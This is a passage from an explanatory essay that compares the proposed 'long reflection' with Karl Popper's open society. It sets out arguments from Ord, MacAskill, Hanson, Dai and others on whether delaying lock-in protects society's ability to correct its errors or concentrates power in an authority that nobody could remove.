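# Whether the long reflection protects or undermines society's ability to correct its errors

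## What the long reflection and the open society are

The long reflection is a proposed future period, lasting at least centuries and perhaps a million years, in which people would work out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps. It would begin only once humanity had made the risk of its own destruction very low. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord developed the idea in interviews and books between 2018 and 2022. Most of the discussion since then has come from effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good.

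The open society is an older idea. The philosopher Karl Popper used the phrase for a society whose institutions let people criticize their rulers and policies and replace them peacefully. He had the dictatorships of the 1930s in mind. The long reflection and the open society both concern error correction, which means detecting that a belief, policy or ruler is mistaken and then changing it.

### Ord's three phases

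Ord set out a strategy for humanity in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, which he defines as risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy it, as would a collapse from which civilization never recovers or a dystopia with no way out. The strategy has three phases: reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving our potential.

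Existential security is Ord's name for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. The second condition is more demanding than it looks. *What is existential security*, an essay built mostly from quotations of the book, reproduces his arithmetic. If humanity cut the risk to 1% per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has survived so far. Suppose instead that each century's risk were a tenth smaller than the last: 1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The chance of surviving every century is then

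(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.46%

The result holds however many centuries pass, because the shrinking risks add up to only 10%. A constant risk would also work if it were small enough, according to the essay. For example, a risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

Before the long reflection can begin, people have to survive the immediate dangers and build safeguards that will keep working against dangers nobody has yet foreseen. Ord expects the safeguards to require major changes to norms and institutions. The civilization that enters the long reflection would therefore already differ a good deal from the present one, and some critics doubt that it could reach that point without making irreversible choices along the way. The EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruists' main discussion site, lists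 global governance and space colonization among the choices these critics have in mind.

In the second phase, humanity, now safe, would decide which kind of future is best. Ord's account, quoted in the blog essay *Reading List Preview* (2022), sets out an aim and two fallbacks. Ideally, people would find the true answer, if moral questions have true answers. Failing that, they would look for the answer they would converge on through an ideal process of reflection. If reason couldn't resolve some disagreements, they would look for the future that best reconciled the remaining views. In an endnote, Ord considers bargains in which people with rival worldviews divide the galaxies among themselves.

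Ord's description of the long reflection can be read in two ways. He compares the period to the Renaissance, in which most people then alive took no part, so he could mean a cultural movement that nobody runs. The blog's author instead infers, from Ord's frequent "we" and from the bargains over galaxies, that he means coordinated action by the whole species. What the long reflection would require politically depends heavily on which reading is right.

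The third phase consists of carrying out whatever the reflection recommended, on whatever scale it recommended.

### How the proposal has varied

MacAskill described the idea two years before Ord's book, in a January 2018 interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published for the careers charity 80,000 Hours as *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. He started from the fact that people have been confidently wrong about morality before. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery. People today probably hold some views that are just as bad and cannot tell which.

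MacAskill's remedy was to reach a state with almost no extinction risk and far more knowledge than people have now, and then to spend a very long time considering what is of value. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the relevant passages. MacAskill pictured perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and compared this to the time a person should spend thinking before choosing a career. Ten thousand years out of a billion is a thousandth of one percent, equivalent to 48 minutes of an 80,000-hour working life.

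He also wanted to settle as little as possible in advance. Participants would commit only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as better empirical knowledge, more empathy and more time. They would not choose a moral method at the outset or start moving to other stars.

In September of that year, MacAskill suggested a larger figure, "a million years or something", in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018). As an example of what keeping options open would rule out, he described people who have obedient AI systems running the economy and simply tell them to find out what is right and do it. He called this reckless, although he has some sympathy for the view that there are moral facts to find. He preferred to have AI systems supply arguments while people made the judgments, perhaps handing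 over more of the decisions very gradually.

The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, gave a different figure, perhaps tens of thousands of years, and Ord guessed that "centuries (or more)" would be worth spending. Nobody derived these numbers from anything. They illustrate how small a delay looks beside a future of billions of years. In every version, safety comes first and irreversible commitments come last. The length still matters in practice, because maintaining an arrangement for 300 years is about as demanding as keeping a constitution going, while a million years is about five times as long as humanity has existed.

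In Ord's book the long reflection is a phase in a strategy, whereas MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), called it an ideal to aim at. That is a weaker claim, and it is less vulnerable to the objection that the full version is unworkable, because people can use an ideal to guide smaller decisions even if they never reach it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *William MacAskill*, he had described it as an indirect utopia, meaning that since we do not know what the best world is, we should aim for a world able to find out. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he similarly argued against steering toward any specific utopia, because locking in today's best guesses could make some errors permanent before anyone can see them.

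### Lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world, such as its ruling values or institutions, becomes practically impossible to change for a very long time. It is narrower than irreversibility, since nearly everything people do is irreversible in a trivial sense. If a parliament passes a bad tax, it cannot give taxpayers back the year in which they paid it, but the tax is not locked in because the next parliament can repeal it. The parliament's rule would be locked in if it abolished elections and had the means to keep them abolished for ten thousand years.

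The standard example of an act said to cause lock-in is spreading to the stars, which MacAskill wanted to put off in the January 2018 interview and again on Fridman's podcast. The settlers would carry their founders' values, including the mistaken ones. Even a radio message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, and a ship would take far longer, so a government on Earth that changed its mind could not practically call the settlers back. It is unclear how much this would lock in those values, because settlements that far apart might well drift away from them. In that case, the irreversible part would be the dispersal itself.

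As defined, lock-in can be good or bad. Ord worries about a civilization that survives but ends up "locked into a terrible form", while a permanent end to slavery would also be a lock-in. MacAskill has noted that preventing a general lock-in of values requires locking in some institutions and ideas, which is known as the lock-in paradox. He favors delay because of option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open because one may learn something before making it.

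### Popper's open society

Popper left Vienna for New Zealand in the late 1930s and wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) there, as part of what he called his "war effort". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he found the first open society in democratic Athens of the fifth century BC, whose citizens had begun to criticize their own beliefs and traditions. Its opposite, the closed society, rests on fixed hierarchy and unquestioning deference to custom and authority. Popper's model of a closed society was Sparta, and he accused Plato of supplying its philosophy by designing an ideal city that would stop all political change. Classicists disputed his reading of Plato and found real errors in it, but his own political theory does not depend on whether that reading is right.

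Popper's case for the open society depends on his view that all knowledge is conjectural, including knowledge of how societies work, and that people improve it by proposing ideas, finding out where they fail and trying again. If that is right, no procedure can reliably pick out wise rulers, and a constitution designed on the assumption that its rulers are wise will have no remedy when they turn out not to be.

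Political philosophers from Plato to Marx had asked who should rule. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, an article for The Economist, Popper (1988) asked instead how people can set up a state so that they can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. His answer was democracy, because a majority can dismiss the government. He did not think majorities are always, or even usually, right, and he knew that people had voted dictators into power. But he thought nobody had yet invented a better way to remove a government peacefully. Even a benevolent dictatorship fails this test, because its subjects have no peaceful way to remove the dictator.

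Popper applied the test literally, judging voting systems by whether voters could hold someone responsible and dismiss them. He opposed proportional representation, in which parties win seats in proportion to their votes, because the resulting coalitions make it hard for voters to throw anyone out. A governing party that loses its majority can find a small partner and stay in power. He was not persuaded by the usual argument for the system, that a parliament should mirror the opinions of the people, because he did not think that the people rule anywhere. He preferred a two-party system, but this preference is contestable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that power in the United States is usually split between two parties, which also leaves voters unsure whom to blame.

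He wanted the same kind of control over policies, so he distinguished two ways of reforming a society. Piecemeal social engineering means changing one institution at a time to deal with a specific problem, and adjusting in light of the results. Utopian social engineering, which he also called holistic, means remodeling the whole society according to a blueprint of the ideal state.

Popper explained why he preferred the piecemeal approach in a 1940 lecture, "Ideal and Reality in Society", reposted on a programming blog in *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022). When a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which effect. The work requires strong central rule by a few people, and it inconveniences so many others that the planners have to stop listening to complaints, including justified ones. The work also takes longer than one lifetime, and if the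 planners' successors want something else, the steps already taken may lead away from the new goal.

Popper's "piecemeal" reforms could be ambitious. His examples included health insurance, courts of arbitration and educational reform, all of which affect millions of people. He also thought that building institutions to prevent armed aggression between states was "not even a very difficult problem". He objected to changes so sweeping that people cannot learn from them, and to the concentrated power needed to push them through.

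### The dispute

The long reflection does not fit neatly into either of Popper's categories. In the 1940 lecture, the Utopian politician insists on settling the ultimate aim before taking any practical step, and Ord's second and third phases follow the same order on a far larger scale. But people in the long reflection would have no blueprint to impose, and they would be putting off the sweeping commitments that Popper feared. Someone who admires Popper could therefore support or oppose the long reflection.

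Defenders of the long reflection argue that a society can correct a mistake only while it is reversible. Elections and criticism are of little use against a decision that no later generation can undo, and with enough technology a single generation, or one faction within it, could make such a decision for everyone after it. They conclude that a society that cares about correcting its errors has to hold off on lock-in, and that letting events take their course risks losing the ability to correct any errors.

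Critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, argue that over centuries somebody somewhere will want to go ahead, so an authority would have to detect and stop such attempts everywhere. It would also have to stay strong enough to do so for as long as the reflection lasted. If it went wrong, as the critics expect it eventually would, people might have no peaceful way of removing it. The critics therefore see the pause itself as the mistake that nobody could correct.

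## The case that avoiding lock-in preserves error correction

Defenders of the long reflection start from the history of moral mistakes. Their argument has five steps:

1. Past societies held terrible moral views with great confidence.
2. Ours probably does too, and we cannot tell which of our views are the terrible ones.
3. Some acts would make our moral errors permanent.
4. If people put those acts off, they will probably find and correct some of the errors in the meantime.
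5. So those acts should wait.

The argument fails without its fourth step, which is easy to overlook. MacAskill acknowledged this in 2018, when Wiblin asked whether humanity should grow and then hand entire planets over to academic philosophy. He answered, in an exchange that MichaelA reproduces, that this conclusion follows if one takes moral uncertainty seriously and thinks moral philosophy can make at least some progress. Defenders disagree with each other mostly about this step, because they have different ideas of how people discover that they were wrong.

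### Errors past and present

MacAskill's example of a past error is Aristotle's defense of slavery on the grounds that some people could have good things in life only if others were slaves. Wiblin and Harris add the example of Immanuel Kant, an early advocate of democracy and international cooperation who also ranked the races by moral worth and thought that women had no place in civil society.

Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our society is probably committing a moral catastrophe, by which he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing that involves much of society. His reason is that nearly every society in history was guilty of one without knowing it. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, which was real progress, but they went on keeping slaves and crucifying people. Williams expects that if a generation ever avoids every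 serious moral error, its parents will probably have made very few. He doubts that his own generation of Americans fits this description, since their parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

He also points out how many ways there are to go wrong. Suppose someone is 95% sure that legal abortion is not a catastrophe, 95% sure that the high rate of imprisonment is not one, and equally sure about 13 other practices. If the questions are independent, the chance of being right about all 15 is

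0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

so at least one of the practices is more likely than not to be a catastrophe. Williams considers this figure conservative, partly because many of the possible errors exclude each other. For example, a country might punish criminals more harshly than they deserve or more leniently than their victims deserve. The probabilities of mutually exclusive errors simply add up, and 15 of them at 5% each would give a 75% chance of catastrophe.

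The figure could also be lower, because moral errors may come in clusters. Someone who is right about which beings matter morally will tend to be right about several practices at once. In the extreme case, where the 15 judgments are either all right or all wrong, the chance of a catastrophe falls back to 5%. Nobody knows how clustered the errors are, so the historical argument, which does not depend on this, is the more convincing of the two.

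Williams wrote for moral realists, who think that moral questions have true answers regardless of what anyone believes. Someone who rejects realism need not accept his conclusion, but the advice to think before acting may still apply. *For A Deep Reflection*, a July 2026 blog essay by a colleague of MacAskill's at the research organization Forethought, uses beauty as an example. A person can doubt that beauty is objective and still expect careful thought to be the best way to make the universe beautiful.

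Most people feel that morality has improved over the centuries, but MacAskill does not think this counts against the second step. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that if the Nazis had won the war, people today would be congratulating themselves on the moral progress that followed. He concluded that nobody, including people who hold present Western values, should lock those values in.

### Making errors permanent, and finding them

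Williams illustrates the third step with the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861. It would have denied the federal government any power to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. Congress hoped it would stop the southern states from seceding, but too few states ratified it. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might turn out to be wrong.

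A constitution binds people only as long as they obey it, so the amendment might not have lasted. Defenders of the long reflection are thinking of acts with more lasting effects, above all the settlement of space. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, people who had left to settle space a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, and people who had left sixty years ago would have taken segregation. People leaving today might take factory farming.

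Williams considered and rejected a strategy of doing as little as possible and avoiding anything with long-term effects. A society that did this would fail the people it ought to be helping, and its children would be as ignorant as their parents. If something as bad as slavery is going on unnoticed, every year of delay in noticing it matters. So he wanted fast intellectual progress, a marketplace of ideas in which good ones spread to the whole population, and a society flexible enough to act on what it learns.

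His proposals for flexibility are mostly mundane. Governments should save money in case they discover that they owe someone compensation. Planners should stop building towns that people can get around only by car. Legislatures should write sunset clauses, so that a law lapses unless people who have lived under it choose to renew it. These proposals are compatible with postponing a few irreversible acts, as long as doing so does not slow everything else down.

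Williams was also willing to consider less comfortable measures if they would speed up moral progress, such as reducing privacy so that researchers could collect more data, and having schools concentrate on the most talented children. He admitted that such extreme measures might themselves need reversing later. So even someone who cares mainly about correcting errors can end up recommending things that an open society would resist.

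The fourth step is the hardest to defend. Aristotle's example weighs against it, since he thought about ethics as hard as anyone of his time and still failed to see that slavery was wrong. MacAskill attributes the end of slavery to a moral revolution that religious dissenters started in the 18th century. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book, Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far. If he is right, a long wait would help only if outsiders could be heard and persuade others.

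Lukas Gloor, whose article MichaelA quotes, worries less about how careful people would decide than about events passing a point of no return before they get the chance. People who defend waiting tend to imagine that careful and well-meaning people will make the eventual decision, but if such people were sure to be in charge, most of the bad futures would already be ruled out. The risk of passing a point of no return is partly why Ord and MacAskill put safety before reflection, although protection against extinction does not by itself keep the wrong people out of power.

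### How close this comes to Popper

Popper and MacAskill both conclude that a society should keep criticism going and keep its arrangements open to revision. Popper's reason is that no procedure reliably picks out wise rulers, while MacAskill's is that no generation can reliably identify its own moral errors.

MacAskill calls such a society a morally exploratory world. In the passages of *What We Owe the Future* that Hanson quotes, MacAskill wants to prevent small lock-ins as well as large ones, increase cultural and political diversity, and protect certain forms of free speech so that better ideas can spread. He says the best ways to improve moral views are reason, reflection and empathy, and using them to persuade other people.

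Ronald Bailey's article in the libertarian magazine Reason, *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, welcomed the book on these grounds. Bailey noted that MacAskill likens his case for political experiments to John Stuart Mill's argument that liberty lets the best ideas win, and that MacAskill counts a world government among the possible causes of value lock-in. He also liked MacAskill's suggestion that people might never need to agree on a single vision of the good, and could instead trade and compromise until nearly everyone had most of what they wanted. Bailey concluded that these ideas should appeal to people who believe in limited government and free markets.

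The book supports Bailey on speech and diversity, but much less on limited government. MacAskill does not accept that a society is morally better because it has more children or a faster-growing economy. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* lists population growth, economic growth and military strength as the kinds of contest he does not favor. He wants persuasion to decide which values spread, and he thinks the most aggressive ideologies would win under complete laissez-faire. To prevent this, he suggests, among other things, international norms that would stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. Such norms would require at least one fairly powerful government.

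MacAskill's most concrete proposal for experiments is charter cities, which have their own laws within a larger country. He imagines Marxist, environmentalist and anarchist ones, so that people could find out by trial which kind of society works best. Quillette's *the problem with longtermism* (2022) objects that a city is not a blank slate for social engineers, and that using one as a laboratory goes against much of what people have learned about democracy. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) adds that MacAskill names only one political experiment with approval, the charter cities of Deng Xiaoping's China, and passes over the massacre in Tiananmen Square.

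Charter cities meet some of Popper's standards but not others. A Marxist charter city would change everything at once according to a blueprint, so its founders could not tell which change had caused which result. But the damage would stay inside one city, and outsiders could compare it with its neighbors. MacAskill also wants fairly free migration, so that residents can leave. If they could also vote the founders out, Popper would have had few objections left.

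Experiments of this kind cannot detect every moral error. In the 2018 interview, MacAskill said that people get no empirical feedback when they are wrong about morality and can find out only by reflecting. This differs greatly from Popper's method of trying things and seeing where they fail, and it fits poorly with the charter cities. A city could be rich, peaceful and popular with newcomers while treating its animals terribly, and the usual measures of success would not show it. Popper relied on complaints from the people a policy hurts, and animals cannot complain. Free speech would help more than charter cities with errors like this one, because somebody has to argue on the victims' behalf.

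Openness is also a moral position that people can dispute. The review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* calls what MacAskill advocates "the open society" and notes that future generations may regret it. The reviewer still considers it the most prudent choice because it leaves them free to decide.

### Dai, Ord and the messy process

In July 2026 the computer engineer Wei Dai argued in *The Long (Self-)Correction* that "long reflection" is the wrong name because it implies that people only need more time to think (Dai 2026). He listed eight flaws that he expects to be hard to fix even with help from AI. In his view, people have no workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and do not realize how bad they are. They treat morality largely as a contest for status, in which careful thought brings little reward. They want power and rank, which one person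 can gain only if another loses them. Flattery and plausible ideologies mislead them. They do not understand philosophy well enough to know how to fix any of this, and they underestimate the whole problem.

Time alone does not remove flaws like these, since a contest for status could go on for ten thousand years without producing any wisdom. Dai proposed a "Long Self-Correction", in which people would work on the flaws before building AI or any other extremely powerful technology. He observes that people have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on these problems over a very long time. He hopes this progress will continue if people preserve the conditions that allowed it and give nobody the power to derail it permanently.

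Ord replied in the comments under *The Long (Self-)Correction* that this was close to what he had always meant. He sees moral improvement as a "very messy process" that runs through philosophy, politics, civil society and religion. It has brought dramatic gains over thousands of years, and he wants it to continue. He thinks people could improve on the current process, but he is wary of giving it a formal structure because this could make it more likely to get stuck. He pointed out that nobody had a formal structure for philosophical progress during the last three thousand years.

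Ord's remarks mostly settle whether *The Precipice* described a cultural movement or a coordinated project. At least the reflecting would be unorganized. He would like it to last thousands of years, and he has calculated that people could take up to millions of years without losing an appreciable share of the future. He pictures it happening before anyone builds superintelligent AI, with the help of narrower tools such as Wikipedia and programs that prove theorems. He would delay only radical choices, so most technology would go ahead.

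Dai agreed with most of this but questioned the order. Ord wants existential security first and reflection afterwards. Dai doubts that people with these flaws can be secure at all, since they might drift into a bad set of values early on, or grow overconfident and end the process too soon. Either mistake could ruin the future as thoroughly as a war. If he is right, security comes only when the correction is nearly finished. Ord answered that it still makes sense to deal with the immediate risks before reflecting, although he conceded that removing every risk first and reflecting second is a simplification. He expects the remaining risks to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

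Both men base their hopes on past progress, and that evidence has weaknesses. MacAskill's remark about a Nazi victory applies here too, because any society will see progress in a history that led to its own values. Changes that people adopted through argument are better evidence than changes that an army imposed, but history contains plenty of both. One commenter attributed the progress to technology and incentives. He argued that machines have made it cheap to do without slaves and that modern media punish public figures who behave badly, while the treatment of animals shows how little people have changed. If he is right, more time would not necessarily bring more progress. It is also difficult to preserve the conditions for progress without knowing which ones mattered.

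Another commenter came closest to Popper. He described societies as machines that learn by trial and error, and he thought that correction would happen on its own as long as errors stay small and slow enough for people to survive them. He would aim only to prevent anything that can't be corrected, and he suggested that this might be much easier than making people wiser. His version doesn't require people to agree on what reflection is for. But it assumes that people who can correct an error will want to, which Dai doubts.

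### More directed versions

Other recent proposals give the process more direction. MacAskill's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026) introduced viatopia, an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open. He now treats the long reflection as one possible viatopia, and adds that the thinking might not take very long with enough help from superintelligent AI.

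In a footnote, he defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. Nobody can measure this, so in practice the idea depends on his list of features. A viatopia would have material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid wars and very little catastrophic risk. It would keep a wide variety of futures possible and organize collective deliberation so that better arguments win over time. Its structures would be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn them.

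MacAskill contrasts this with Popper's piecemeal engineering, which he considers insufficient. He argues that superintelligence will bring many enormous problems at once, and that people who only fix the most urgent one will have no way to set priorities. For example, they would not know whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to grow wiser. A commenter named Simon asked for a case in which the two approaches would recommend different things, since piecemeal reformers also want wealth, knowledge and peace. The clearest difference may be that a piecemeal reformer would not count the loss of distant options as a reason to turn down an immediate benefit.

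In another reply, David Mathers pointed out that the essay did not mention concentration of power or wealth. Dai objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so a society cannot arrange for better arguments to win until it has settled how to recognize them. He thinks this would take a breakthrough in understanding philosophy itself. Without one, whoever designs the deliberation would have to decide what counts as a good argument, and could easily build in their own mistakes.

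MacAskill has since given power more attention. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of his 2026 interview with Wiblin, lists key questions about viatopia, including how widely power is spread and who holds it. He compared the task to the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process for making decisions and left the results open. Americans have amended their constitution 27 times, so the comparison is reassuring only if people in a viatopia could amend its structures too. He also wants those structures to be hard to overturn, which works against making them easy to amend.

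*For A Deep Reflection* proposes a process that is more directed still. It agrees that the world cannot freeze for a thousand years while people think, and expects AI to make this unnecessary by doing more thinking in a few years than people could in a millennium. But it insists that nobody should transform the universe through "the accidental and unplanned decisions of private actors", and not only because this could lead to atrocities. It argues that a highly advanced civilization will get far more of whatever it aims for than of anything else, so a small mistake about what is good could waste nearly everything. For example, if pleasure is what matters but people maximize the satisfaction of desires, they will miss almost all of the possible value.

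In population ethics, for example, some philosophers hold that a world is better the more total welfare it contains. Others count only welfare above some threshold and subtract the shortfall of everyone below it. If the threshold is 1 and a civilization creates a trillion minds with a welfare of 0.5 each, it adds half a trillion units of value by the first theory and subtracts half a trillion by the second.

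The essay takes this as a reason to work out the right answer before acting. A Popperian would be more inclined to avoid staking everything on one theory. A commenter under the essay argued similarly that every step in a long chain of reasoning may be wrong, so people have to keep checking their conclusions against the world, including in morality. The commenter would let reflection and expansion go on side by side. That works for errors people can survive and undo, but the essay is about decisions they may be unable to survive or undo.

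### Which versions fit the open society

Ord's messy process and MacAskill's morally exploratory world fit Popper's label most easily. In both, anyone can criticize the prevailing view, nobody has the job of declaring the right answer, and there is no ruler to remove. Dai's version fits almost as well, because he insists that nobody should have the power to derail the process permanently. But his list of flaws could tempt somebody to do the correcting on other people's behalf, and several commenters thought "The Long Correction" sounded Orwellian.

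Whether viatopia would be an open society depends on details that MacAskill has yet to supply. It would be one, with an unusually long planning horizon, if citizens could change the rules of deliberation and dismiss the people who run it. Otherwise, it would resemble a milder version of Plato's republic.

The Deep Reflection has the weakest claim to preserving error correction. Its purpose is to reach a decision and then carry it out across the galaxy for billions of years, whereas Popper's reformers never stop revising. It also depends on AI for most of the thinking. A commenter on Dai's post credited moral progress to large numbers of people with different blind spots, who point out each other's errors. He worried that this process would weaken if a few AI systems produced most of the arguments, because they would tend to share the same blind spots. Greater intelligence would not help much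 if every participant had the same blind spot.

All of these judgments concern how people would reflect. Every version except pure trial and error also needs somebody to prevent irreversible acts in the meantime, and even the commenter who favored trial and error wanted to prevent anything that couldn't be corrected. The last three thousand years, Ord's model for an unstructured process, offer little guidance on how to do this, because nobody had the means to settle the galaxy before philosophers finished arguing.

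## The case that a coordinated pause concentrates power

Critics of the long reflection think that whoever prevents the irreversible acts could be more dangerous than the acts themselves. No single critic has published the whole case, so this section reconstructs it from writers who had different targets. Hanson argued in October 2021 that stopping irreversible change would take a world government, and that such a government might never step down. Felix Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, had already questioned whether people could even begin the pause without making momentous decisions first. Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objected to a lack of consent, but he was attacking longtermism in general, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Popper, who died in 1994, explained why central planners govern badly, but he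 had revolutionaries in mind rather than philosophers who want more time to reflect.

### Stopping ordinary change

Hanson thinks irreversible change usually comes from many small local choices rather than a single dramatic decision, such as launching a ship to another star. These choices are correlated because people come to want and expect the same things. Within a few decades, they add up to changes that a society could undo only at enormous cost. The car-dependent towns that Williams wanted planners to stop building are an example. Families bought cars, builders put houses farther out, and shops followed the houses, but nobody decided that whole regions should be unlivable without a car. After fifty years, the only way to reverse the change was to rebuild the region.

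To prevent this sort of change for centuries, a government would have to supervise ordinary decisions about where people live, what they buy and how they raise their children. It would have to do this everywhere, because places that kept changing would cause the others to change too. Hanson thinks much weaker coordination could prevent nuclear war, asteroid strikes and pandemics, which he considers exceptional and localized dangers. In his view, coordination strong enough to stop ordinary social change would deserve the name "world government".

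Hanson counts a change as irreversible if undoing it would be very expensive. A defender of the long reflection could instead forbid only changes that nobody could undo even with unlimited money and cooperation, but that standard would rule out almost nothing except extinction. It would permit even a global dictatorship, since everyone could in principle refuse to obey it at once. Defenders fear lock-in because it is practically impossible to reverse, so they can't easily object when Hanson uses a practical standard too.

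Ord's examples also give Hanson some support. In *The Precipice*, Ord wants people to put off bold steps, including genetically improving human biology and letting people adopt a wide variety of new biological forms, until they are confident about their aims. Anyone who enforced this delay would have to inspect fertility clinics worldwide and tell parents what they may not do for their children.

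Stocker is also concerned about the time before the pause. Ord wants humanity to reach existential security first, but Stocker doubts that people could eliminate existential risks without making irreversible decisions. They would need very different political structures, perhaps a global government or a single dominant power. Many people would have to give up short-term gains, and he concludes that only authoritarian institutions could stop them from pursuing their rational self-interest.

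That conclusion is too quick, because democracies often impose rules, such as fishing quotas, that stop people from acting in their own rational self-interest. People often vote for a rule that binds them because it binds everyone else too. But fishermen who accept a quota can hope to see more fish within a few years, whereas people who accept a long pause may be doing it for people who will live thousands of years later. It is much harder to count on every new generation being that generous.

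Ord saw part of this danger. He wrote that a world government with a single point of control could itself increase existential risk, by leading to global totalitarianism or permanently locking in bad values. He guessed that it would work better to have only the binding international rules needed to keep one or two countries from endangering everybody. But he was writing about existential security, and those rules might not be enough for the long reflection, since a ban on releasing pathogens, for example, would not stop people from gradually re-engineering their descendants.

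### Why the pause might not end

A world government would be less worrying if people could rely on it to step down, but Hanson gives two reasons why this one might not. People who grew up in a static world, where the main public activity was debating values, would get used to it, and many would come to see it as ideal. And if ending the pause required a strong consensus, any small group could block it.

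A simple model shows how the two reasons interact. Suppose that 20 blocs of countries all have to agree to end the pause, that they vote once every 25 years, and that each bloc is 80% likely to say yes, independently of the others. The chance that they all agree in a given vote is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 1.2%

Over a thousand years, the blocs would hold 40 votes and have about a 37% chance of agreeing at least once to end the pause. If life in a static world makes each bloc only 50% likely to vote for ending it, the chance of agreement at each vote drops to about one in a million. The vetoes would therefore make the pause hard to end, but it would become close to permanent only if attitudes also changed.

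Real blocs would not vote independently. If the reflection succeeded and people converged on an answer, the blocs might all vote yes. The model fits best when the reflection has failed and the blocs still disagree, but they would then have the least reason to keep going.

It is hard to say how far attitudes would shift. For much of prehistory, tools barely changed over tens of thousands of years, so people can evidently live with very little change. But nobody was holding them back by force, and people who knew what they were missing might be less patient. Stocker suspected that they would instead be too patient. He asked why people who could keep up a collective philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

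Hanson returned to the subject in his 2022 Overcoming Bias review of *What We Owe the Future*. He conceded that more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt, but he objected to the power needed to arrange it. He wrote that values could stop changing if one power took over the world and forbade any deviation, or if competition among many groups ended with the values that spread best. MacAskill wants to limit the competition, for example with norms against any country becoming too populous. Hanson replied that any power able to limit competition between cultures might end up fixing everyone's values itself. He guessed that values would converge much faster under such a power than if the competition continued. He had "global mobs" in mind as well as central organizations, so he evidently thought worldwide social pressure could do similar damage without a government.

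Hanson also wrote that MacAskill does not even consider this risk. That is an exaggeration, because the lock-in paradox is in the same book and Hanson quotes it. In an earlier post on Crooked Timber, Schliesser notes that MacAskill is rather critical of world government because he worries about moral homogeneity. A fairer complaint is that MacAskill does not apply this criticism to whoever would enforce his own proposals. Schliesser also points out that MacAskill credits military rivalry with producing new technology, which counts against world government, but two chapters earlier warns that a great-power war might lead to human extinction. Someone who believes both needs a way to keep states from fighting without merging them.

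Hanson doubts that any power could hold its values fixed forever. If he is right, an eternal pause is also less likely, which somewhat weakens his own position. But a pause that lasted a thousand years longer than needed would still be bad.

### Why the authority would govern badly

Hanson's argument explains why the enforcing authority would be powerful. Popper's explains why it would have trouble noticing its mistakes.

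In *The Open Society And Its Enemies*, Popper considered a well-meaning dictator. He needs to know whether his measures are having the effects he intended, but authoritarian rule discourages criticism, so he seldom hears from the people who could tell him, those his measures hurt. A Utopian planner is worse off because he has to ignore complaints to get anything done. Powerful interests also come to depend on the plan's success, and people who have sacrificed a great deal for the plan become dogmatically attached to it.

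In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), quoted in *Quotation of the Day 860* (2014), Popper also argued that a planner can easily centralize power but cannot centralize the knowledge needed to use it wisely, because that knowledge is scattered over many individual minds. The planner therefore simplifies the problem by using education and propaganda to make people's interests and beliefs more alike.

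Popper never applied this to a pause, but it would apply to Hanson's world government. Its officials would have to know which of billions of small choices were about to add up to something permanent. They would not know why people were making those choices, and their work would be much easier if everyone wanted roughly the same things. But a long reflection depends on people disagreeing and changing their minds. The officials would also have a special reason to dislike the argument that the pause should end.

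Larks argues in *the long reflection as the great stagnation* that keeping an economy static would cut deliberation off from reality, so the people deliberating might reason worse than people whose ideas have to work in practice. Larks admits that the long reflection may not strictly prohibit growth.

Popper thought that Utopian planning makes sense only if there is one unchanging ideal and a rational method for finding both that ideal and the best means of reaching it. He did not believe any such method existed, so he expected planners who disagreed about the ideal to settle the matter by force. If he was right, reflection is unlikely to find the true answer Ord hopes for. Ord's fallback, a bargain between rival worldviews, avoids this problem as long as the parties are roughly equal in power, but an enforcing authority that had ruled for centuries would be more powerful than any other party.

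Another of Popper's objections also applies to the long reflection. He thought that every generation, including the living one, has a claim to help if it is suffering, and he warned that advocating a grand plan can easily become a way of postponing action until conditions are better. Ord can reply that he would postpone only radical choices, but this would still delay help for people suffering from a disease that only a radical change to human biology could cure.

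### Large reforms without a dictator

In *We can work it out*, part of a book defending the open society, J. McKenzie Alexander (2024) argues that Popper was wrong to reject large-scale reform.

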